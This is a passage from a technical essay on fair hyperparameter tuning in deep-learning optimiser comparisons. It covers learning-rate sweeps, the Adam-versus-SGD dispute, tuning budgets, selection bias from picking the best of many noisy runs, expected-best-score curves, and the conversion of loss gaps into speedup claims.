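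The second sweep also shows that the parabola fits poorly at high learning rates. AdamW's losses stayed within 0.004 of one another for rates from 0.002 to 0.007, but rose from 3.484 at the best rate to 3.865 at 0.009 and 4.217 at 0.01. In the runs by Wen and colleagues, doubling AdamW's rate from 0.016 to 0.032 raised the loss from 3.538 to 7.781. A rate that is too high can therefore raise the loss far more than one that is too low by the same factor.

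Away from this cliff, researchers can fit a parabola to the trials and use its minimum instead of the best grid value. With c = 0.01 and a seed noise of 0.003, three trials spaced a factor of two apart around the best rate typically bring the error below 0.001. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) uses such fits and extends the grid whenever the fitted minimum lands on an edge.

*Muon Meets Mamba* describes a broad plateau in one set-up, where the average loss over two seeds varied by less than 0.015 between Muon learning rates of 0.01 and 0.025. But a variation of nearly 0.015 would be enough to change the winner in many optimiser comparisons.

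### The hyperparameters that stay fixed

Trying every combination of five values for four hyperparameters takes 625 runs. Most comparisons therefore tune the learning rate and perhaps one or two others, and leave the rest at published defaults. This can be unfair because the best value of one hyperparameter often depends on the values of others.

In SGD with momentum, step size grows with 1/(1−β), so someone who tunes the learning rate α at β = 0.9 and then tries β = 0.95 at the same α also doubles the step size. *Accelerating Muon with Spectral Residual Correction* (2026) tunes the learning rate before the momentum, but the problem should be smaller there because Muon rescales its momentum before each step. On each model, tuning selected the same learning rate for all four methods, so a shared grid was harmless for them.

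In the common form of AdamW, the weight decay per step is αλ, where α is the learning rate and λ is the weight-decay coefficient, so a learning-rate sweep at fixed λ also changes the decay per step. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) therefore runs a new learning-rate sweep at every weight-decay value. *Tune the Baseline First* instead varies α and αλ separately, so it can change the learning rate while keeping the decay per step the same.

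*Tune the Baseline First* tested a claimed improvement to Muon that scales the weight decay. It measured the gap between the original and modified versions at hyperparameters predicted from earlier runs, and again after tuning both. Most of the gain came from a badly tuned baseline. A small advantage remained, and it grew with model size.

Muon also needs a second learning rate, for the parameters that AdamW trains alongside it. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* uses the rate tuned for plain AdamW. *Activation-Keyed Momentum* (2026), which proposes a variant of AdamW, tunes the second rate separately, because tying it to the main rate made the steps too small for the embeddings and output layer. Wen and colleagues also tuned it separately, and they give this as one reason Muon did better in their benchmark than in the one by Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi.

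Tuning on shorter runs saves compute but can shift the best learning rate. For its two larger models, *Accelerating Muon with Spectral Residual Correction* gave each tuning trial a tenth of the full number of tokens. The mixture-of-experts study tuned its larger model on 1 billion tokens and trained it on 3 billion. To allow for the longer run, it multiplied both learning rates by 0.7, a factor based on earlier measurements. If the best rate always fell by this factor when training length tripled, tuning at a tenth of the length would choose a rate about twice too high. With c = 0.01, that error adds about 0.011 to the loss. It cancels in the comparison if it is the same for both methods, but that isn't a safe assumption for two very different optimisers.

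### Does Adam generalise worse than SGD?

The choice of fixed hyperparameters was central to a long dispute about Adam. Wilson and colleagues argued in 2017 that Adam and similar methods, which adapt the step size for each weight, find solutions that do worse on new data than SGD's.

They began with an artificial problem for a linear classifier. Each example has one feature equal to its label, which is 1 or −1, two features that always equal 1, and several that no other example shares. On this problem, Adam, RMSProp and AdaGrad give all non-zero weights the same size. A new example has only the first three features in common with the training examples, so its score is proportional to its label plus 2. This is positive for both labels, so the classifier puts every new example in the positive class. SGD makes no errors if the training set has more than a third as many positive examples as negative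 ones.

Wilson and colleagues then compared five methods on an image classifier and three language tasks, repeating each experiment five times. They tuned the initial learning rate and how it decayed, but left the other hyperparameters at their defaults. The adaptive methods did worse on new data than SGD with or without momentum, even when they reached the same or a lower training loss.

Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, reran the image experiment with the original code. They got the original result when they used the original learning-rate grid. They then also tuned the momentum and Adam's ε, a small number added to the denominator of its update, using 16 trials per optimiser in the final search range. With this tuning, all four methods they tested had almost the same test error.

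Choi and colleagues did the same for two DEEPOBS problems. Schneider, Balles and Hennig had tuned only the learning rate, and found Adam about four points behind SGD with momentum on CIFAR-100. Choi and colleagues reproduced that order with the same limited tuning. When they changed only the search space, by tuning all the optimiser hyperparameters, Adam came first, SGD with momentum second and plain SGD last.

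#### The inclusion argument

Choi and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect this. If ε is much larger than √v̂, the denominator in Adam's update is almost the same for every weight:

$$\alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} \;\approx\; \frac{\alpha}{\epsilon}\,\hat m_t$$

This is SGD with momentum at a learning rate of α(1−β₁)/ε, apart from Adam's correction for the first steps, which a suitable learning-rate schedule can cancel. With ε = 1,000, α = 100 and β₁ = 0.9, for example, Adam behaves like SGD with momentum at a rate of 0.01. Since Adam can imitate every setting of SGD with momentum, its best possible result can't be worse:

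$$\inf_{\alpha,\beta_1,\beta_2,\epsilon} L_{\text{Adam}} \;\le\; \inf_{\alpha,\beta} L_{\text{momentum}}$$

In the same way, SGD with momentum can't do worse than plain SGD, because setting β to zero turns it into plain SGD.

The argument requires unlimited tuning. A search with a finite number of trials may not find the settings that make Adam imitate SGD with momentum, and no ordinary grid for Adam contains a learning rate of 100. Choi and colleagues therefore tested whether the argument holds in practice, with between 10 and 100 trials per optimiser. They ran a wide first search, used it to choose a search space for each optimiser on each task, and checked that the best values were not near the edges of that space. On all four main tasks, the more general method was never worse than its special case, within the error bars.

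In the rerun of the image experiment, Adam caught up when the final search range for ε was 10⁶ to 10¹⁰, far above the usual default of 10⁻⁸. At such values Adam is effectively SGD with momentum, so the tie shows very little about adaptive step sizes. But in a separate test with their own code, Choi and colleagues removed the gap by tuning only the learning rate and its decay, leaving ε at its default. On a transformer language model, with ε searched between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³, Adam needed only 60 per cent as many steps as SGD with momentum to reach the target error. Wilson and colleagues had measured a real difference, but it depended on their tuning procedure and was not a general weakness of Adam.

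Choi and colleagues suggest treating Adam with a fixed ε and Adam with a tuned ε as two different optimisers. Wilson and colleagues tested only Adam with a fixed ε, so under this distinction their earlier results don't contradict those of Choi and colleagues.

### Counting the cost of tuning

If Adam needs hundreds of trials to match SGD with momentum, its best possible result may be of little use to somebody who can run only ten. Prabhu Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020) made this objection to Choi and colleagues in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*. They also pointed out that search ranges chosen by hand for each task rely on knowledge that a user with a new problem doesn't have. They wanted a benchmark to measure how quickly an automatic search finds good settings, as well as how good the best setting is.

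They illustrated this with two imaginary optimisers, E and F. E has the lower minimum, but only in a narrow range of settings, while F does nearly as well over a wide range. The parabola can put numbers on this. Suppose the search draws B learning rates at random, evenly on a logarithmic scale, from a range extending R doublings either side of the best rate. Ignoring seed noise, the expected loss of the best trial is

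$$L^* + \frac{2cR^2}{(B+1)(B+2)} .$$

If R is 5, the range spans a factor of about 1,000. Suppose E has a best loss of 3.000 and c = 0.04, and F has a best loss of 3.010 and c = 0.002. With four trials, E is expected to reach 3.067 and F 3.013, so F is clearly ahead. They are about level at 12 trials, and at 64 trials, E leads by 0.010.

To measure this on real tasks, Prabhu Teja S and colleagues trained networks with each optimiser, using many random settings. They then repeatedly drew a small number of these results, kept the best from each draw, and averaged the best results. This gives the expected performance for any number of trials without running a new search each time.

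On the classification tasks among the nine problems, tuning only Adam's learning rate gave better average results than tuning all its hyperparameters for budgets of up to 16 trials. With more trials, full tuning did better on three datasets. At every budget, Adam with only the learning rate tuned was the most likely to be best across all nine problems. The SGD variants were about 20 per cent behind it at small budgets and 10 per cent behind at large ones.

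These results also depend on the search ranges. Prabhu Teja S and colleagues set them by running a wide search on the DEEPOBS tasks and keeping the settings that came within 20 per cent of the best result. They did not count this search in the budget. Eight of the nine benchmark problems also came from DEEPOBS, so the ranges suited most of them. The range for ε stopped at 1, far below the values at which Adam had matched SGD with momentum in the rerun by Choi and colleagues. A different range for ε could have changed the results for fully tuned Adam at every budget.

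### Eleven optimisers tuned one setting at a time

In 2025, Wen and colleagues studied the question on current language models with a much more thorough search. They tuned eleven optimisers, including AdamW, by coordinate descent. For one hyperparameter at a time, they tried every value on the grid while holding the others fixed, and accepted a new value only if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. They cycled through the hyperparameters until no change passed this threshold. For AdamW, they tuned eight hyperparameters: learning rate, weight decay, warm-up length, β₁, β₂, ε, gradient clipping and batch size.

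The experiments covered six settings, with models of up to about half a billion parameters. In one example, AdamW reached a loss of 3.298 with its initial configuration. Without any change to the learning rate, a longer warm-up lowered the loss to 3.282, and halving the batch size brought it to 3.263. This improvement of 0.035 is larger than many published gaps between optimisers.

Full searches at every size would have taken too much compute, so Wen and colleagues identified the hyperparameters whose best values changed with model size or training length, and retuned only those in six further settings. Muon had one such hyperparameter, the learning rate, and AdamW had four. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, they predicted the best values from those of smaller models. When they ran a full search for AdamW at that size, the predicted values gave a loss within 0.003 of the best one found.

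#### Weak baselines

Several papers that claimed a twofold speedup used an AdamW baseline based on the GPT-3 recipe, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Wen and colleagues retuned only that learning rate for a model with about 100 million parameters, and AdamW became nearly twice as fast. A twofold speedup over the untuned baseline could therefore come entirely from the baseline's learning rate.

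A baseline can be weak even after its learning rate has been tuned. The paper that introduced the optimiser Sophia tuned AdamW's rate, but its software did not fully shuffle the training data. Wen and colleagues found that this made high learning rates unstable, so the best rate for AdamW was much lower than it would have been with proper shuffling. The original paper on SOAP, which also works on whole weight matrices, ran a separate search for its baseline and claimed a speedup of 1.4. This claim was among the closest to the results of Wen and colleagues, who measured 1.2 to 1.3 on two of their model sizes.

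Using the same values for both methods can also be unfair. The optimiser Lion uses only the sign of its momentum, so apart from weight decay every weight moves by exactly the learning rate α at each step. Lion's best weight decay λ was about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW. At 130 million parameters, giving Lion AdamW's value of 0.1 raised its loss from 3.549 to 3.562. Much of the difference in weight decay is explained by the learning rates, because each step removes a fraction αλ of each weight. In these runs Lion's learning rate was 0.002 and AdamW's was 0.008, so their best settings removed similar fractions per step, 0.0012 for Lion and 0.0008 for AdamW.

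#### A threshold about as large as the noise

The acceptance threshold of 0.003 is at the low end of the usual seed noise for small language models. If the noise is 0.003, the difference in loss between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.0042. A change with no effect will then pass the threshold in 24 per cent of trials, and a change that really improves the loss by 0.006 will fail equally often. If the noise is 0.001, only 2 per cent of changes with no effect will pass.

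The published sweeps give only weak evidence of how noisy these runs are. For AdamW on a model with 520 million parameters, the loss was 3.110 at ε = 10⁻¹⁰, but 3.115 or 3.116 at three much smaller values. All four values are so small that they should hardly affect training, which suggests that two runs can differ by 0.005 by chance. Rounding may have made the runs at the three smallest values identical, so their close agreement does not show that the noise is low. Repeating the best configuration with new seeds would measure the noise directly.

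Errors of 0.003 hardly affect the conclusion that retuning the GPT-3 recipe nearly doubled its speed, but they matter when rankings are close. Methods with more hyperparameters also have more chances of a lucky trial.

Coordinate descent can also get stuck when two hyperparameters depend on each other. Let x and y be their distances from the best values, in doublings, and suppose the extra loss is 0.01(x+y)² + 0.001(x−y)². At x = 2 and y = −2, the extra loss is 0.016. On a factor-of-two grid, moving either hyperparameter one step towards its best value raises the extra loss to 0.019. No other change to a single hyperparameter helps, so the search stops there. Moving both one step towards their best values would lower the extra loss to 0.004. Wen and colleagues therefore describe their settings as optimal only for changes to one hyperparameter at a time.

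### Three meanings of fair tuning

#### Equal grids

Giving every method the same learning rates can favour one of them, as the results for AdamW and Lion at 130 million parameters show. The table gives their final losses from the sweeps by Wen and colleagues, with a weight decay of 0.1 for AdamW and 0.7 for Lion. A dash means no result is listed.

| Learning rate | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | – | 3.579 |
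| 0.001 | – | 3.549 |
| 0.002 | – | 3.552 |
| 0.004 | 3.550 | 7.806 |
| 0.008 | 3.529 | 7.828 |
| 0.016 | 3.538 | – |

On a shared grid from 0.0005 to 0.004, Lion would reach 3.549 and AdamW 3.550, assuming AdamW does no better at the three lower rates, so the two would appear tied. On a shared grid of 0.004 and 0.008, Lion would fail completely. The only informative comparison of the three gives each method three rates centred on its own best value, and AdamW wins it by 0.020.

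#### Equal numbers of trials

A comparison can give each method its own grid but the same number of trials. This is easy to check and reflects the compute a user would need for tuning, but it searches less thoroughly for methods with more hyperparameters. *Activation-Keyed Momentum* adjusted for this by making the number of trials roughly proportional to the number of tuned hyperparameters. If trials that stopped early are counted as fractions, AdamW got 66 trials for two hyperparameters, Muon got 115 for three and the new method got 129 for four, or between 32 and 38 per hyperparameter.

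Even with 129 trials for the new method and 66 for AdamW, the searches weren't equally thorough. On a full grid, 66 trials would cover about eight values of each of AdamW's two hyperparameters, while 129 would cover only three or four values of each of the new method's four. The actual search concentrated on promising regions, so the imbalance was probably smaller. Separate searches were clearly necessary, because the new method's best learning rate was less than a tenth of AdamW's.

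#### Equal closeness to the optimum

If both methods end up the same distance in loss above their own best results, the tuning errors e_A and e_B cancel. This is the right standard for comparing the methods when well tuned, though meeting it may take many more trials for one method than for the other. Nobody knows either method's true optimum, so researchers can only check for signs that they are near it: the best value is not at the edge of the grid, a finer grid brings little improvement, and further changes to other hyperparameters make no real difference.

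Prabhu Teja S and colleagues tested two versions of Adam, one with only the learning rate tuned and one with all hyperparameters tuned, and the three standards rank them differently. If both use the same learning-rate grid and leave everything else at its default, they are the same method and tie. With 16 trials each, tuning only the learning rate did better on average on the classification tasks. If both are tuned equally close to their optimum, full tuning does at least as well, because its search includes every setting available to the other version. Tuning only the learning rate is therefore the better choice for a user with 16 trials, while a laboratory that will reuse its settings for years has good reason to tune the rest as well.

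## What happens when the best of many noisy runs is picked

Each extra tuning trial gives an optimiser another chance at a good learning rate and at a lucky seed. If we keep the trial with the lowest loss, we can't tell which of the two produced it. That loss is therefore, on average, lower than the same configuration would reach if it were run again, which is a form of selection bias. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) described the same bias in decisions generally, where anyone who picks the option that looks best on uncertain estimates should expect it to turn out somewhat worse than estimated.

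### Why the winning trial looks too good

Suppose k configurations are equally good, with a true mean loss of μ and a seed noise of σ, and each runs once. Trial i ends at a loss of μ − σzᵢ, where zᵢ is its luck, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The lowest loss belongs to the trial with the largest z, so its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{lowest loss}] = \mu - m_k\sigma, \qquad m_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,k\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz .$$

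Here φ is the normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that one trial's luck is below z. The power is k − 1 because the other k − 1 trials must all be less lucky than the winner. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives code for twice this integral. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a short formula that closely approximates the integral itself, (0.2069 ln(ln k) + 0.942)⁴.

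| Equally good configurations, k | Expected false gain, in σ | False gain in loss if σ = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.0017 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.0035 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.0046 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 0.0059 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.0067 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.0075 |

The bias from picking the best trial grows fastest over the first few trials. With five trials, the best score is already too high by more than one standard deviation on average, while going from 50 to 100 trials adds only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

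The bias from picking the best run is largest when the configurations are equally good. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) derives an upper limit on this bias, which is reached when all the options have the same distribution, and proves that the bias is never negative. Smith and Winkler (2007) found in corrected simulations that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. A configuration that is far better than the rest wins whatever its seed, so its win is little evidence that the seed was lucky. But once a search has discarded the bad learning rates, the remaining configurations are often closer to equally good, as the best quarter of settings were in the runs of Omi and colleagues.

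### Fifty trials against five

The bias matters most when one method in a comparison gets more trials than the other. Suppose a new method gets 50 trials and a baseline gets 5, every trial has the same expected loss μ, and the seed noise has a standard deviation of 0.003. The expected loss of the best trial is then μ − 0.00675 for the new method and μ − 0.00349 for the baseline. The expected false gain is 0.0033, slightly more than the seed noise.

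The new method will also win 91 per cent of such comparisons. All 55 runs come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best, and 50 of them belong to the new method.

Equal numbers of trials cancel the bias only if the two methods are equally noisy. With 25 trials each, a method with noise of 0.006 gets a false lead of 0.0059 over one with noise of 0.003. This can favour the baseline, as it would in *Muon Meets Mamba*, where AdamW varied far more between seeds than Muon did.

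*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) resampled a large set of finished runs to measure the bias from picking the best-scoring setting. The bias grew with the number of settings and shrank with the number of seeds per setting. With ten seeds or fewer, choosing the best setting separately for each task gave several times as much bias as choosing one setting for all tasks. Methods with more hyperparameters tend to benefit most from this bias, because people try more settings for them.

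### What fresh repeats repair

Running the winning configuration again with new seeds removes the bias from its score. The luck in the new runs did not affect which configuration won, so their mean is an unbiased estimate of its true performance.

That mean should exclude the winning trial, because averaging it with nine new runs keeps a tenth of its bias, or 0.22σ if it was the best of 50 equally good trials. Tuning on several seeds also leaves a bias if the published figure comes from the same runs, as it did in *T-MUON*. With three seeds per learning rate and five equally good rates, the best average is too good by 1.16σ/√3, or 0.67σ.

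Fresh repeats can't improve the choice. Let the true losses of the settings have a standard deviation of η around their average. The winning trial then appears better than an average setting by m_k√(η² + σ²), which splits into a real part and a lucky part:

$$m_k\sqrt{\eta^2+\sigma^2} \;=\; \frac{m_k\,\eta^2}{\sqrt{\eta^2+\sigma^2}} \;+\; \frac{m_k\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\eta^2+\sigma^2}} .$$

If the true spread between settings, η, equals the noise between runs, σ, half of the apparent gain is luck. With 50 trials, the chosen setting is on average 1.6η better than the mean setting, while the best of the 50 is 2.2η better. Repeating the chosen setting will measure its gain accurately but cannot show whether one of the other 49 is better.

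#### Three ways to spend sixty runs

A researcher with 60 runs per optimiser might use 50 to choose a setting and reserve the other ten for fresh repeats of it. The table compares three ways of using the 50. Its last three columns give the expected true gain over an average setting, in units of η, assuming that luck and true quality are both normally distributed.

| Design | Use of the first 50 runs | η = 3σ | η = σ | η = σ/3 |
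|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tune on one seed | 50 settings, once each | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Tune on several seeds | 10 settings, five seeds each | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Repeat the top few | 40 settings once, then the best five twice more | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Tuning on five seeds beats tuning on one only when the noise is large compared with the differences between settings. Otherwise it loses more by trying fewer settings than it gains by measuring them better. Repeating the top few settings, and ranking these five finalists by the average of all three of their runs, does at least as well as the other methods in all three cases because it doesn't repeat settings that are probably poor.

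Schmidt and colleagues tuned on one seed and then ran the chosen setting with ten, which is close to the first design. When most settings are far apart, there's little reason to do anything more complicated. Once the search has narrowed to a few similar learning rates, rerunning the best ones with new seeds is more useful than trying more settings.

#### How often the choice goes wrong

In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) looked for overtuning in seven public collections of tuning results. Overtuning, as they define it, occurs when a search replaces its leading setting with one that scores better on validation data but worse on test data. Among searches where tuning brought some real improvement, about 60 per cent showed no overtuning. In about 10 per cent, the final choice was worse than the default or the first setting tried.

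The noise in those searches came largely from small validation sets, so the 10 per cent figure can't be assumed to hold for optimiser comparisons. Lennart Schneider and colleagues found very little overtuning in the three collections that consist of neural networks, FCNet, LCBench and PD1. The overtuning they did find there affected accuracy more than log loss. The remedies they discuss include re-evaluating the best few settings and "racing", which stops testing a setting as soon as it looks unlikely to win.

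Even a good estimate for the chosen setting doesn't show what another search would have chosen. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes repeating the whole procedure, including tuning, and averaging the results. This measures what a user who tunes the method can expect, but it multiplies the total compute by the number of repetitions.

### When more tuning seeds did not help

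In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) tested how many seeds are needed for tuning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards by trial and error, and its results often vary widely between seeds. The researchers tuned one learning algorithm on Acrobot, a simulated two-jointed arm, and another on Pendulum, a simpler balancing task.

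The experiments used three search methods. Random search draws settings independently. DEHB gives many settings short runs and continues only the promising ones, and PB2 can change the settings during training. Each search scored settings by their average over 1, 3, 5 or 10 tuning seeds, and the settings it chose were then tested on ten new seeds. The table gives the average test scores, where lower is better.

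| Tuning seeds | Acrobot, random search | Acrobot, DEHB | Acrobot, PB2 | Pendulum, random search | Pendulum, DEHB | Pendulum, PB2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136.8 | 341.3 | 353.7 | 168.3 | 150.5 | 840.7 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 381.1 | 411.3 | 159.0 | 144.8 | 171.0 |
| 5 | 116.8 | 465.1 | 471.8 | 397.8 | 350.2 | 661.3 |
| 10 | 100.1 | 464.8 | 474.4 | 150.2 | 318.6 | 468.6 |

Increasing the number of tuning seeds from one to three improved four of the six results, but increasing it from three to five made all six worse. Eimer and colleagues conclude that using more than three tuning seeds generally lowered test performance, and suggest that scoring every setting on many seeds makes the search harder.

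The evidence for a turning point at three seeds is weak. Random search did best on Pendulum with ten seeds, and on Acrobot its ten-seed result was almost level with the best. The five-seed result of 397.8 has a standard deviation of 485.5 across searches, so a few very bad choices could account for it. Extra seeds per setting should improve random search's choice on average if it tries the same number of settings, so a decline has to come from chance or from trying fewer settings.

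The gap between tuning and test scores is much clearer. With one tuning seed on Acrobot, the settings DEHB chose averaged 70.6 during tuning and 341.3 on new seeds, where lower is better. A paper that reported its own method on the tuning seeds and the baseline on new ones could therefore show a large false advantage. To avoid this, Eimer and colleagues recommend separate tuning and test seeds, and the same tuning budget for every method.

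### Picking the seed, the checkpoint or the dataset

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, searched for lucky seeds by training a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, for 30 seconds each. Accuracy averaged 90.02 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.23, and ranged from 89.01 to 90.83. He also fine-tuned three pretrained networks on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, with 50 seeds each. Each network's best and worst seeds differed by about 0.4 points in accuracy, a gap he says the field widely treats as significant.

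These extremes are about what the normal distribution predicts, so the winning seeds need no special explanation. The best of 10,000 draws should be 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.89 points, and Picard's best seed was 0.81 points above. For a standard ImageNet network, where the standard deviation was 0.10 points, the best of 50 should be 0.22 points above the mean, and the actual best was 0.21 above.

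Picard nevertheless concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Jordan found evidence against this for fully trained networks by splitting the CIFAR-10 test set in half. Runs that happened to do better on one half did not tend to do better on the other.

Few researchers deliberately search thousands of seeds. Picard was more worried that they search by accident, because every small change to a method also produces a new random result. Suppose an inventor tries 20 versions of an update rule, none of which makes any difference, and keeps the best. The expected false gain is 1.87σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, or 0.0056 in loss if σ is 0.003. The published tuning budget would probably include none of those 20 runs.

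Reporting a run's lowest checkpoint loss instead of its last is also a form of selection, because the loss fluctuates during training. If the losses at ten checkpoints fluctuated independently with a standard deviation of 0.002, the lowest would be about 0.003 too low on average. Neighbouring checkpoints usually have similar losses, which makes the error smaller, but it still favours whichever method fluctuates more. A separate test set, like the one Gorishniy and colleagues used, removes this error from the final score.

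Choosing which datasets to show can mislead as much as choosing which runs to show. When two equally good methods have one run each per dataset, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 1.41σ. The new method will lead on about five of ten datasets by chance. If a paper shows only the three with the largest leads, the average lead will be about 1.5σ, or 0.0045 when σ is 0.003. Choosing the most favourable of several metrics has a similar but weaker effect, because metrics from the same pair of runs tend to rise and fall together. Rerunning the datasets shown with fresh seeds would reveal a false lead, but readers also need the results for the other seven.

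### The expected-best-score curve

Instead of one best score, a paper can report how the best score depends on the number of trials. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a curve that does this without any extra training. Somebody runs a random search of B trials and records their validation scores v. The curve then estimates the expected best score of a smaller search with n trials:

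$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[\text{best of } n] = \sum_v v\,\Bigl(\hat P(V\le v)^n - \hat P(V<v)^n\Bigr)$$

The estimated probability P̂(V ≤ v) is the share of the B trials that scored v or less. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n trials scored v or less. Subtracting the chance that all n scored below v leaves the chance that the best score is exactly v.

Suppose three trials reach accuracies of 70, 72 and 75 per cent. For n = 1, the curve gives their mean, 72.3. For n = 2, the best score is 75 with probability 5/9, 72 with probability 3/9 and 70 with probability 1/9, so its expected value is 73.4. Prabhu Teja S and colleagues later applied the same idea to optimisers.

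The curves for two models can cross, so which one looks better can depend on the number of trials. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of a simple logistic regression and a convolutional network to sort film reviews into five grades. Logistic regression had the higher expected best accuracy with fewer than ten trials, and the network was ahead with more. A table of best scores would have shown only that the network won, by 40.5 per cent to 39.8.

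They also used the curve to estimate how much tuning went into an earlier paper's result. For one question-answering model, the expected best score from their search matched the published figure only after 55 trials, or about 18 GPU-days. Only 10 per cent of 50 language-processing papers from 2018 gave the number of tuning trials.

#### What the curve leaves out

The formula is biased low because it allows the same trial to be drawn twice, and a repeat cannot raise the best score. In the three-trial example, the three possible pairs of different trials have best scores of 72, 75 and 75, which average 74.0, whereas the formula gives 73.4. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this bias is general and proposed averaging over sets of different trials instead. Their version is unbiased, but *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a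 Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compared such estimators by bias, variance and mean squared error and found that neither approach was more accurate everywhere.

Uncertainty is a bigger problem than bias. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) compared two text classifiers using 25 trials of each. In one sample, the second classifier overtook the first after 20 trials by the original formula and after 13 by the unbiased one. In another sample of the same size, it never did. The usual bootstrap intervals understate this uncertainty because resampling can't produce a score better than the best one observed. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only about 70 per cent of the time at n = 20, even though each was computed from 50 trials.

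Lourie and colleagues derived confidence bands for the curve that shows how the best score improves with the number of trials. Their bands contain the true curve at the stated rate, and they use the median best score instead of the mean. For one language model, bounding the curve at 80 per cent confidence took about 6.25 times as many trials as the curve covered, so a comparison at 20 trials would need 125.

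All these methods assume independent random trials, so they don't apply to the coordinate descent of Wen and colleagues, where each trial depends on the last. The curve also depends on the search range, since a narrow range around a known good setting makes any optimiser look easy to tune.

Seed noise also raises the curve. Even if 50 settings are equally good, the curve rises by 2.25σ between the first trial and the fiftieth. Comparing two methods after the same number of trials removes this error if the methods are equally noisy. If they aren't, the chosen settings need to be rerun with new seeds.

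### "But practitioners keep their best run too"

If users train ten networks and deploy the best, the average of the ten runs seems the wrong number to report. Bethard (2022) goes further in *We need to talk about random seeds*, arguing that people should tune the seed like any other hyperparameter. He found risky practices, among them using a single fixed seed, in more than half of 85 language-processing papers.

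Keeping the best run helps when lucky runs are also better on new data. It did in Jordan's fine-tuning of BERT-large, where seeds that did well on validation data also tended to do well on test data. With the smaller BERT-base, the top 15 per cent of seeds on validation data were only 0.09 points above average on test data. Keeping the best of ten CIFAR-10 runs would appear to gain 0.23 points on the images used to choose it, but the real gain would be about 0.01.

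Language-model pretraining is probably closer to BERT-large in this respect, since very little of the seed noise in the OpenEuroLLM runs came from the finite validation set. But users benefit from picking the best run only if they deploy the network it produced. If someone picks the best of ten small runs and then trains one large model with the same settings, the large run has new seed noise, so the relevant number is again the mean.

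When best-of-k is the right measure, researchers have to state k and use the same k for every method. They should say whether the k runs differed in their settings or only in their seeds, and score the chosen run on data not used to choose it. They should also report the mean and standard deviation of all k runs with that score, for readers who will train only once.

The best of ten runs is also a noisy measurement, with a standard deviation of 0.59σ. The difference between two methods' best runs therefore has a standard error of 0.83σ, while the difference between the means of the same 20 runs has a standard error of 0.45σ. Comparing the best of ten runs per method is about as precise as comparing the means of three runs per method.

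The discarded runs count towards the total compute as well. If a new optimiser reaches the baseline's loss 1.4 times as fast, but only in the best of ten runs, getting that model takes about seven times the compute of one baseline run.

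## From a loss gap to a general claim

Fresh repeats can confirm that one optimiser's final loss is 0.005 lower than another's, but few readers know whether that is a large gap. Papers often convert the gap into a speedup, then suggest that the speedup will hold for larger models or longer training. The conversion magnifies seed noise, and the wider claim needs evidence from those larger models or longer runs, which the repeats did not cover.

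### How a loss gap becomes a speedup

Wen and colleagues compute speedups from the curve introduced earlier, which gives AdamW's final loss for a data budget D at one model size:

$$\hat L(D) = \alpha D^{-B} + \beta$$

Here α is a fitted constant, not the learning rate. The loss would approach β with unlimited data, and B sets how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks. If a new optimiser reaches a loss of L_new on D_new tokens, solving the equation gives the data AdamW would need to match it:

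$$D_{\text{AdamW}} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{L_{\text{new}}-\beta}\right)^{1/B}, \qquad \text{speedup} = \frac{D_{\text{AdamW}}}{D_{\text{new}}}$$

The slope of the curve shows how an error in the loss affects the answer:

$$\frac{dL}{dD} = -B\alpha D^{-B-1} = -\frac{B(L-\beta)}{D}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{|dD|}{D} = \frac{|dL|}{B(L-\beta)}$$

Only the part of the loss above β appears in the denominator. That part shrinks as training gets longer, so the same error in loss corresponds to more and more data.

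Wen and colleagues also fitted one curve to all their model sizes together. For AdamW, the part of the loss that depends on data is 276.4 × D^(−B), with B = 0.2804. The table uses these values and a seed noise of 0.003. Its last column allows for noise in both methods' runs.

| Training tokens | L − β | Data equivalent of 0.003 in loss | 95% margin on a speedup from one run each |
|---|---|---|---|
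| 2.6 billion | 0.633 | 1.7% | ±5% |
| 21 billion | 0.353 | 3.0% | ±8% |
| 85 billion | 0.238 | 4.5% | ±12% |
| 193 billion | 0.189 | 5.7% | ±16% |

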